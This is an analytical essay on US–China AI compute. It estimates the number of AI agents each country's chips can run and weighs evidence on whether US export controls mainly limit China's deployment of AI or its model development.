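In the article that RAND republished, Heim asks readers to think of AI systems as remote colleagues who do mental work through a computer. Each one needs chips to run, so he reasons that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, can deploy roughly ten times as many AI workers in areas such as drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research. He thinks this matters more than having the best model, because a narrow lead on benchmarks is temporary, while extra labour raises productivity across the economy and the advantage compounds.

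The step from chips to workers is mostly arithmetic. The step from workers to national power is much harder to defend.

### Counting the workers

An AI worker is one agent running continuously, so the basic calculation is:

AI workers = output tokens the fleet generates per second / output tokens per second one agent needs

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) supplies most of the inputs. It treats about 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed users will accept. It estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can generate 400,000 tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model with 32 billion active weights, if each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At 35 tokens per second each, one rack could therefore run about 11,400 agents at once.

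Coding agents send longer requests, averaging around 25,000 input tokens. At that length, all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could generate about 6 billion tokens per second. Those chips amounted to about 8.4 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 40% of the world's AI compute. Each H100-equivalent could therefore generate about 700 tokens per second, enough to run 20 agents.

For the fleets, take 15 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 2.5 million for China. The six-to-one ratio is the middle of the earlier estimates of serving capacity, with and without rented chips. If half of each fleet serves agents, then:

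United States: 15 million × 0.5 × 20 = 150 million AI workers

China: 2.5 million × 0.5 × 20 = 25 million AI workers

Both totals are probably too high because the rate is for Nvidia's newest systems. DeepSeek's servers could average about 880 output tokens per second per chip in early 2025, but they processed fewer than four input tokens for each output token, compared with 25 in this calculation.

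The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | US workers (millions) | Chinese workers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 150 | 25 |
| 8,000 input tokens per request | 500 | 83 |
| 128,000 input tokens per request | 13 | 2 |
| Model the size of V4-Flash (13 billion active weights) | 370 | 62 |
| Model the size of Kimi K3 (104 billion active weights) | 46 | 8 |
| 100 tokens per second per agent | 53 | 9 |
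| 20% of chips serving agents | 60 | 10 |
| 80% of chips serving agents | 240 | 40 |

Text length matters most, changing the answer fortyfold. Part of that effect comes from Epoch AI treating every request as new, while a real agent can reuse the cache from its previous step. But long conversations also fill the chips' fast memory with caches, and SemiAnalysis notes that operators then have to move some caches to ordinary memory or disks. Faster agents probably need more chip capacity than the table shows, because a chip has to handle fewer requests at once to answer each one sooner.

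Each of these changes applies to both countries, so none affects the ratio between them. The ratio changes when the countries make different choices. If American companies ran models the size of K3 and Chinese companies ran models the size of V4-Flash, China would have 62 million workers and the United States 46 million. If both used the same model but China put 80% of its chips into serving agents and the United States 20%, the American lead would shrink to 60 million workers against China's 40 million.

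Heim's proportional claim therefore holds only if both countries use similar models and put similar shares of their chips to work. A country short of chips has good reason to differ on both. It may well choose small models, and a count of its AI workers would then not show the shortage, because the shortage would limit what each worker can do.

Direct measurements could replace some of these assumptions. AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark described on Artificial Analysis' *All articles* page, replays recorded coding sessions and measures how many agents a system can run at acceptable speed. Its main score is agents per megawatt, which suits a buyer short of electricity, but agents per chip would be more useful for China.

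### Why published estimates disagree

Published counts range from a few million to almost two billion, partly because they measure different fleets.

| Estimate | Chips counted | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, autumn 2025 | OpenAI's chips for inference | 7 million (range 400,000 to 300 million) |
| *How Many Digital Employees*, March 2026 | The world's | 6.8 million |
| Li and Bye, October 2026, frontier models | Chips made with memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 | 33 to 171 million |
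| Li and Bye, with V4-Pro | The same | 1.9 billion |
| AI 2027, forecast for the end of 2027 | 6% of one leading company's compute | 1 million, at 50 times human speed |

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* starts from the number of tokens a person processes in a working day. A person thinks at about 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. By that measure, GPT-5's 19 trillion daily tokens were equivalent to 80 million people. Epoch AI's other measure uses software tasks from METR, which tests how long a task AI can complete. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a day's work. By this measure, the same daily tokens were equivalent to only 2.4 to 24 million people. The estimate of 7 million digital workers combines the two measures and applies only to tasks the model can do.

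The same conversion gives very different numbers of workers depending on how human output is measured. An agent writing 35 tokens per second produces about 3 million a day. That equals the output of nearly 13 people if measured by thinking speed, but between 0.4 and 4 people if measured by METR's tasks. China's 25 million agents could therefore do the work of 9 million to more than 300 million people.

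*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that an AI worker runs 40 hours a week and produces 57.6 million output tokens a month, or 100 tokens per second while working. Its estimate of the number of AI workers for the whole world is lower than Epoch AI's for OpenAI alone. One of its three methods divides the roughly $90 billion a year that customers paid AI providers by the cost of an AI worker. This method measures how much customers were buying, which may be far less than the chips could supply.

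*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates the number of AI agents from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips the industry can make. Running day and night, agents using frontier models would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The number of agents is 11 to 58 times higher with V4-Pro than with frontier models, a much larger gap than that between the American and Chinese fleets.

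AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the fewest workers per unit of compute, largely because each one thinks at 500 words per second. The same token output would supply about 19 million ordinary agents running at 35 tokens per second. A company can use its tokens for many slow workers or fewer fast ones, and fast ones are better for work that must be done in sequence.

The capacity to run agents is also growing faster than chip counts suggest. Inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the world's average unit of arithmetic became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents.

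This growth is worldwide, but it comes mostly from chips China cannot legally import. If China's chips had not improved by this measure while its arithmetic capacity grew as fast as everyone else's, a six-to-one American lead would have become nearly eleven to one. That is an upper limit, because Huawei's chips are improving and the fleet estimates for the end of 2025 already include part of the change. But Heim's ten-to-one ratio, which looked too high for 2025, may be about right for late 2026.

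### From workers to national power

Ten times as many workers rarely produce ten times as much. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives an extreme example from AI research. In its model, a thousandfold increase in top research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold, because the researchers have to share the same compute for experiments. If the relationship follows a power law, progress grows with the number of workers to the power 0.47:

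10^0.47 ≈ 2.9 and 6^0.47 ≈ 2.3

A tenfold lead in AI researchers would then give about a threefold lead in speed. In the model, the American lead would shrink less than this suggests, because the country with more AI workers would also have more compute for experiments. Even if compute for experiments were not a bottleneck, someone would have to divide the work and combine the results. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, identifies this as a possible limit on progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

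In routine work, the value of extra capacity is often limited by how much work there is to do. An insurer that can process ten times as many claims gains little unless it has ten times as many claims.

Human workers also make a country's lead in total labour smaller than its lead in AI labour. Suppose two countries each have 100 million office workers, and AI does the work of another 10 million people in the first and 1 million in the second. The first country has ten times as much AI labour but only 9% more labour in total. If AI instead does the work of 1 billion people in the first and 100 million in the second, the totals are 1.1 billion and 200 million, and the first country has 5.5 times as much. Heim's ratio starts to describe national power only when AI workers do more than people do, so his claim is a forecast about a later stage of AI.

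For some tasks, the quality of AI workers matters more than their number. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardest network, and a thousand more copies of it would probably have failed too. OpenAI's later Astra models broke in on every completed run. A few good agents can also do a lot of damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A limit on the number of Chinese AI workers would hardly have affected those attacks.

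China could also concentrate its chips on the work its government cares about most. The AI Futures Project imagined a scenario in which the United States had five times China's compute overall, but the leading American project had 15 to 20% of the world's compute and a national Chinese project had 10%. The American project would then have at most twice the compute of the Chinese one. However, the Chinese project would use two-thirds of China's compute, leaving only a third for everything else, including the factories, banks and hospitals where Heim expects AI workers to matter.

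AI workers of a given quality are also quickly getting cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the compute needed fell just as fast, a country with a sixth of another country's chips could run as many equally capable workers about eight months after the other country did. The true delay is probably longer, because some of the fall in price comes from better chips and lower profit margins. By then, the other country would also have more and better workers.

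### Adoption as a rival limit

An economy with enough chips to run 150 million AI agents gains nothing from the spare capacity if it uses only 10 million. In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of workers in jobs vulnerable to automation, such as bookkeeping and data entry. These workers have handed AI three times as many suitable tasks as people in safer jobs, but still only a fraction of what it could theoretically handle. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* calls differences in turning AI into useful work a "conversion gap" and suggests that it could divide countries as well as firms.

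The Chinese figures are harder to interpret. ByteDance's Doubao Work passed 8 million daily users in November 2026, about three months after its launch, and the official token count rose roughly seventeenfold in the year to June. But one product's user count is not comparable to a survey of workers, and the token count does not separate work from other use, so these figures cannot establish which country has adopted AI more widely.

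JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that Washington is betting on the most capable models, while Beijing is betting on rapid adoption across the economy, with cheap models that are good enough and AI built into physical systems. This describes strategy and provides little evidence of how well it is working, but it suggests how China might gain more from fewer tokens. For example, a factory that uses a small model to cut waste may benefit more than an office that uses a large one to write longer reports.

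Jason Hsu, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says in *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race* that access to a particular chip is no longer China's main constraint. He thinks the harder problems are electricity, data centres, cooling, networks and organisations able to fit AI into their operations. He also thinks China can run finished models on weaker chips, as long as it has them "in large quantities".

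That proviso concedes much of Heim's point, because Heim says China lacks quantity. Hsu is more persuasive about the type of chip. Blocking the H200 will not stop Chinese factories from using AI if Huawei can make enough adequate chips, but if Huawei cannot, good organisation will only help China use up its capacity sooner.

In the starting case above, if the United States used a fifth of its 150 million AI workers, or 30 million, China would need to use all 25 million of its own to come close. Faster adoption can therefore make up for most of a sixfold shortage while American firms are slow to adopt. It can't once American firms catch up, unless each Chinese AI worker does more valuable work.

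### When chips become the limit

Meta's AI use gives some idea of how much capacity heavy adoption requires. The company's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI converts this to around 1 million output tokens per employee per day, about a third of what one continuously running agent produces. At that rate, China's 25 million AI workers could support about 75 million people, or 23 million if the AI workers ran on a model as large as Kimi K3. If everyone worked the same eight hours and the chips sat idle for the rest of the day, those numbers would fall to 25 million and 8 million.

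Doubao Work already has about 8 million daily users, though most of them surely use far fewer tokens than Meta's staff. Ordinary office use is therefore unlikely to exhaust China's chip capacity soon, but tens of millions of people using large models as intensively as Meta's staff do would exhaust it.

Demand may reach the limit of capacity quickly. Epoch AI's May estimate is that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while supply, for a fixed model and text length, is growing 3.4-fold, so demand gains on supply by a factor of about three each year. If China and the United States had equal demand and these rates applied to both, China, with a sixth of the capacity, would reach its limit about 20 months before the United States. This is the best reply to Hsu and JPMorganChase, because it implies that successful adoption would expose the shortage.

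Li and Bye's October figures suggest instead that the industry could end up with a glut of agents. They calculate that if only 20% of the planned compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, they would earn only about $1 trillion at the end of 2027. The two estimates conflict partly because one is measured in tokens and the other in money, and many of the new tokens are cheap. Neither estimate is firm enough to predict when China will run out.

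An observer can learn more by watching what happens when supply changes. If a Chinese cloud company adds 10% more chips and its token sales soon rise by about as much at the same price, chips were the limit. If the new chips mostly sit idle even on weekday afternoons, the limit was demand. If use barely responds to a price cut, customers probably lack suitable tasks or staff who know how to use agents. If use jumps until the company has to impose caps, the company lacks chips. Surveys could also ask firms why they don't use more agents, to separate those that can't buy enough from those that have no use for more.

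Chip shortages and slow adoption can both limit AI deployment in one country at the same time. Anthropic has reduced its users' quotas at peak hours, according to Epoch AI, even though the United States has most of the world's chips and most American workers do not yet delegate tasks to AI. In China, Tencent's president said in November 2025 that a chip shortage was holding back cloud revenue, and Zhipu turned away customers who wanted coding agents in early 2026. Chips were clearly the limit for those customers, but more chips would make no difference to a factory that has not yet found a use for an agent.

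## Separating the controls from other causes

Even when a chip shortage clearly limits a Chinese company, US controls may not be the cause. Analysts can't directly observe how much of the shortage would disappear if Washington lifted the controls, so they can only estimate it by examining the other causes and looking for comparisons in which the controls differ but little else does.

### Chips that Beijing turned away

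Washington was willing to allow sales of some of the chips that China lacks. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Beijing withheld approval to bring in about 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong. Measured by arithmetic speed, those chips would have added about a third to the stock inside China at the end of 2025. Beijing had also discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025, after Washington allowed its sale.

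Howard Lutnick's remarks suggesting that China had bought no H200s at all, which Graylin cited in spring 2026, are out of date. *H200断供后，国内云厂商的AI服务会不会跟着涨价？* (智能生活手册, 2026), an AI-generated article that draws on Nvidia's results, puts the company's latest quarterly revenue from licensed chips of the H200's generation in China at $2.4 billion. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. Nvidia has since confirmed that it stopped shipping H200s to China. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) mentions difficult American licence conditions as well as Beijing's reluctance, so the shortfall in H200s cannot be attributed to Beijing alone.

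If Washington only eased its terms for the H200, Chinese companies might get few additional chips, because Beijing could still refuse them. If Washington lifted all its controls, the companies could order much better chips without the threat of being cut off, and Beijing might well allow the purchases. Beijing prefers domestic chips partly because of the controls. But Asia Society's essay in favour of the controls points out that China has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, so Beijing might have discouraged some imports anyway.

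### Shortages outside China

Companies that can buy Nvidia's chips freely have also run short of them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that chips for rent without a contract had sold out. It attributes the shortage partly to Anthropic, whose annualised revenue more than tripled in a quarter, and partly to the popularity of open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5. The same demand raised the prices of memory, optical fibre and gas turbines. In November 2026 Nvidia said that customers renewing rental contracts for H100-generation chips were paying up to twice the old price (张, 2026, *英伟达GPU租赁价格上涨，摩尔、寒武纪、壁仞等国产算力股走强*).

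American developers rationed their services too. In March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "our GPUs are melting" and temporarily limited image generation in ChatGPT. Anthropic added weekly limits to its Claude subscriptions that August and later reduced quotas at peak hours. In December 2026 Elon Musk said that SpaceX urgently wanted to rent GB300s to run its Grok models, so it could keep the part of Colossus 2 it had not rented out for training (金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%* (2026)). SpaceX had the world's largest AI data centre and, like Moonshot, was still choosing between serving customers and training models.

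Usage caps and slow service at busy hours also happen without an embargo, so they are weak evidence that an embargo is causing them. The Chinese cases look more severe. Zhipu turned away most new customers for its coding plan and Moonshot stopped selling subscriptions, while the American companies mostly limited existing users. But Zhipu and Moonshot are also much smaller, and small companies have more trouble getting chips in any country.

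The United States is also an imperfect comparison group because the controls affect it. Chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China go to other customers, many of them American. If Washington lifted the controls, Chinese companies would gain chips and American ones would lose some. A simple comparison of the two countries combines both changes, so it overstates how many chips China would gain.

The shortage of Chinese-made chips has several causes. Kok and colleagues quote an analyst who says that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. Strong demand explains part of the delay, and US restrictions on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory explain another part. Those restrictions are separate from the rules on finished AI chips, so attributing the whole delay to "chip controls" is unclear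 without specifying which rules the term includes.

### Money and sudden demand

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a paper on competition with China, argues largely for tighter controls. But it acknowledges that Chinese laboratories lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute, as well as the compute itself. Lifting the controls would not solve the shortage of money.

Prices give a rough idea of how the two problems combine. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reports that a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips costs about $550,000 in the United States and about $1 million in China, where US rules ban its sale. Suppose an American developer has $100 million to spend on servers and a Chinese start-up has $10 million. The American developer can buy about 182 servers and the start-up 10. The difference in budgets accounts for a factor of 10 in that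 eighteenfold gap, and the higher Chinese price for a factor of 1.8. The example understates the effect of the controls, since nobody could buy thousands of smuggled servers without pushing the price up further.

The controls also make money harder to raise and less useful. After the November rule, bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Restricted access to high-end chips is the most critical cost burden on China's AI data centres, according to an analysis described in *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026).

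Differences among Chinese companies help separate the controls from other causes because all of the companies face the US rules. Gasgoo's *Not Hype, the Compute Shortage Is Real* cites a Chinese broker's view that only the top cloud companies can get relatively sufficient high-end compute, while smaller clouds and model developers remain far short. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba raised its capital spending by 60%, to $7.6 billion, in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up can't raise its spending on that scale. The controls make chips scarce for everyone in China, but a company's size and early orders largely determine whether it has to turn customers away.

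Demand has also grown too fast for suppliers to keep up. Xie Rendong of Tencent's financial cloud business told a conference that Chinese demand for compute was growing three times faster than supply, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. At the same conference, Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, said that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time" because chips are often of the wrong type or in the wrong place.

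The market for older Huawei chips fits his description. *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma*, from the price-reporting company Shanghai Metals Market, says that owners struggle to sell servers with a version of the Ascend 910B. One operator was renting them out for 2.61 yuan per chip per hour, when an H100 in China rented for about 13 yuan. An H100 is usually counted as equivalent to about 2.6 of these chips, yet it rented for about five times as much. Customers were paying extra for Nvidia's chips, which the controls restrict. Idle Huawei servers are therefore poor evidence that the controls have no effect.

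### Four tests

**The same model on different hosts.** If a Chinese developer serves its open-weight model more slowly than foreign companies do, or refuses more requests, the model itself can't be the reason. In the August comparison of V4-Pro, DeepSeek was about as fast as two of the three other hosts. This is little evidence of a shortage specific to China, but the comparison covers only one model and doesn't measure refused requests.

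It would be fairer to compare cost at equal speed. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.2 · Performance per Dollar* does this for Zhipu's model on two kinds of Nvidia chip. Nobody seems to have compared Zhipu's own service with its foreign competitors this way, hour by hour. Kimi K3 would be a good candidate for such a comparison because it has several foreign hosts.

**Before and after a rule change.** The rule of November 2026 is a poor natural experiment so far. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had already begun requiring its cloud partners abroad to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese. AsiaOne reported that Chinese companies had also hurried to rent chips before the rule came out, and existing operators have until February to get a licence. Chinese services could therefore easily look normal in December and deteriorate in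 spring.

The crackdown on smuggling in early 2026 offers a better comparison, because we have prices for the same server in China and the United States. In late 2025 a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China and $500,000 in the United States. By April 2026 the Chinese price had risen by 75%, to about 7 million yuan, and the American price by 10%. The Chinese premium grew from about 18% to over 80%. A worldwide shortage should have raised both prices, so most of the difference probably comes from US enforcement. By August the Chinese price was about $1.1 million, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. These prices are strong evidence that enforcement made Nvidia's best chips scarcer in China, but those chips are useful for both training and serving.

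**Rents inside and outside China.** If the controls make compute scarce in China, renting it should cost more there than elsewhere. The Chinese H100 rents below come from a broker's note summarized on the finance site CFi.CN. SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026) gives the H200 rent, and The Next Web (2026) gives the highest reported rent for a B300 server. The table assumes eight chips per server, 730 hours a month and 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

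The foreign H100 prices come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The other two prices are what Nebius charged customers without a contract until October, as reported in 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

| Chip | Rent in China (dollars per chip per hour) | Rent elsewhere (dollars per chip per hour) |
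|---|---|---|
| H100, mid-2026 | 1.66 (June) | 2.82 (first half) |
| H100, autumn 2026 | 2.45 (November) | 2.74 (October) |
| H200 | 3.58 (August) | 4.50 |
| B300 | up to 4.86 (April) | 7.85 |

Chinese rents were lower in every row, the opposite of what the test predicts. The H200 and B300 rows are weak evidence because renting without a contract usually costs more. The H100 rows are stronger evidence. Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* gives a consistent figure from a broader index, 16.5 yuan per H100-equivalent hour on 20 November, or about $2.47 including tax. But that index also includes Huawei chips and gaming cards, which are cheap for their arithmetic speed.

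One explanation is that Chinese customers could rent the same chips in Malaysia. As long as that was legal, an owner in China could not charge much more than the foreign price. So for an ordinary H100, money and the worldwide shortage may have limited Chinese companies more than the controls did. But the quotes are mostly for single servers, and the market for large clusters is different. Musk said in December that rents for big, fast clusters were still rising sharply, while those for clusters below about 5,000 chips were falling.

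The November rule makes this test much more useful because, if the rule works, rents should rise in China and fall in Southeast Asia as Chinese tenants leave. The H100 rent around Beijing had already risen by 48% between June and November, but this may reflect the earlier rush or the general rise in demand. SMM (2026) has published daily H100 and H200 rents for Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia since September, so anyone can check whether rents fall there while they rise in China.

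Comparing a Chinese developer with an American one that has similar revenue should remove the effect of money, but good matches are hard to find. Alibaba's cloud and compute business had revenue of about $9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate slightly above Anthropic's in the spring, but Alibaba also sells general computing and owns its data centres. MiniMax, with revenue of $117 million in half a year, would have to be compared with a small American company that also trains large models and serves the public. A European developer such as Mistral, which can buy Nvidia chips freely, might be a closer match.

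Even a good match would hide part of the controls' effect. If the controls lower a company's revenue, as the chip shortage did at Tencent's cloud business, comparing it with a foreign company of equal revenue leaves that loss out of the measured effect.

### Whether deployment is the main effect

To decide whether the controls act "mainly" on deployment, one has to compare a gap in capacity with a gap in model quality. Both can be expressed in months. If the two countries' capacity grows at the same rate, then:

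lag in years = ln(US capacity / Chinese capacity) / ln(yearly growth factor)

The United States has six times China's capacity, and capacity is growing between 3.4-fold and 4.6-fold a year, so China is about 14 to 18 months behind in the inference it can supply.

Estimates of the lag in models are shorter. Graylin estimates two to three months, and Anthropic says "at least several months". On AISI's longer hacking test, open-weight models trailed by about seven months. The gap in capacity therefore looks at least twice as wide as the gap in models, as Heim expected.

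But the controls did not cause all of either gap. Rhodium Group's projections come closest to isolating the effect of policy on capacity. They put the ratio for 2027 at seven to one under a deal-making policy and twelve to one under strict controls. By the same formula, that difference is worth only four or five months. It is not the full effect of the controls, because even the looser policy would keep some of them. Still, the projections suggest that the United States would have a large lead in capacity even without controls. Nobody has published a similar calculation for models. The observed lag probably understates what well-enforced controls would do, since Chinese developers have trained on rented and smuggled chips and on the outputs of rivals' models.

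"Mainly" is therefore a fair description of where the gap was wider until mid-2026. It is less certain as a claim about what the controls caused, and it may not hold in 2027. Before the November rule, IFP projected that the compute available to Chinese companies abroad would grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Much of that growth is now in doubt, and the first warnings are about model development. Tencent's president said that reduced access could delay a future Hunyuan model and that "it sets everyone back in China".

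An analyst can easily count the same loss twice. Suppose a developer loses 1,000 chips because of the rule, of which 400 were training models and 600 were serving customers. If its managers move 300 other chips from serving to training, training loses 100 chips and serving loses 900. However they divide the loss, it totals 1,000. An analyst who estimates the delay to the next model as if training had lost all 1,000 chips, and the lost service as if serving had too, doubles the effect of the rule. Inference used in reinforcement learning can also be counted twice, and it belongs with training even though the chips are generating tokens.

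### How supporters and critics read the evidence

Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It calls intelligence the most important because better models drive the others. It also says compute is essential for serving customers, and that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. Anthropic therefore accepts much of the deployment argument but ranks deployment below intelligence. It believes that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

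Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would benefit from the restrictions it recommends. That is a reason to check its claims, though Chinese executives have said much the same about their need for chips. A more serious problem is that Anthropic can explain almost any result, by crediting the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blaming evasion if they keep up. Laboratories have evaded the controls in at least some cases, and a White House adviser has said that Moonshot used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. But the explanation has become testable only now that Washington has restricted renting chips. If enforcement holds and distillation becomes harder, the gap should widen well beyond several months.

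Asia Society has published essays for and against the controls. The one in favour comes closest to the deployment argument, with its claim that building a model is very different from "serving it to the planet." Its evidence from Zhipu and DeepSeek is weaker than presented, because American companies had similar troubles. The rising premium on B300 servers would have been better evidence.

Graylin counters that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls. This is good evidence that the controls have not kept Chinese models far behind, but it doesn't show that they had no effect, because without them the gap might have closed sooner or disappeared. It also does little to weaken the deployment argument, which predicted that the models would converge. His claim that Chinese companies are already deploying "good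 enough" AI at massive scale is more relevant to that argument, although ByteDance can serve a huge audience while other companies turn customers away.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites smuggling, more efficient algorithms, and the growing importance of spreading AI through society as reasons to doubt that chips are a lasting chokepoint. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong, cheap model. A single successful model, like a single outage, proves little, because the controls could still have made that model later, smaller or harder to serve. Chatham House would add other restrictions, including limits on who can query advanced models and checks on cloud customers. The growing importance of spreading AI through society may even favour controls on chips,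 because it takes a great deal of inference.
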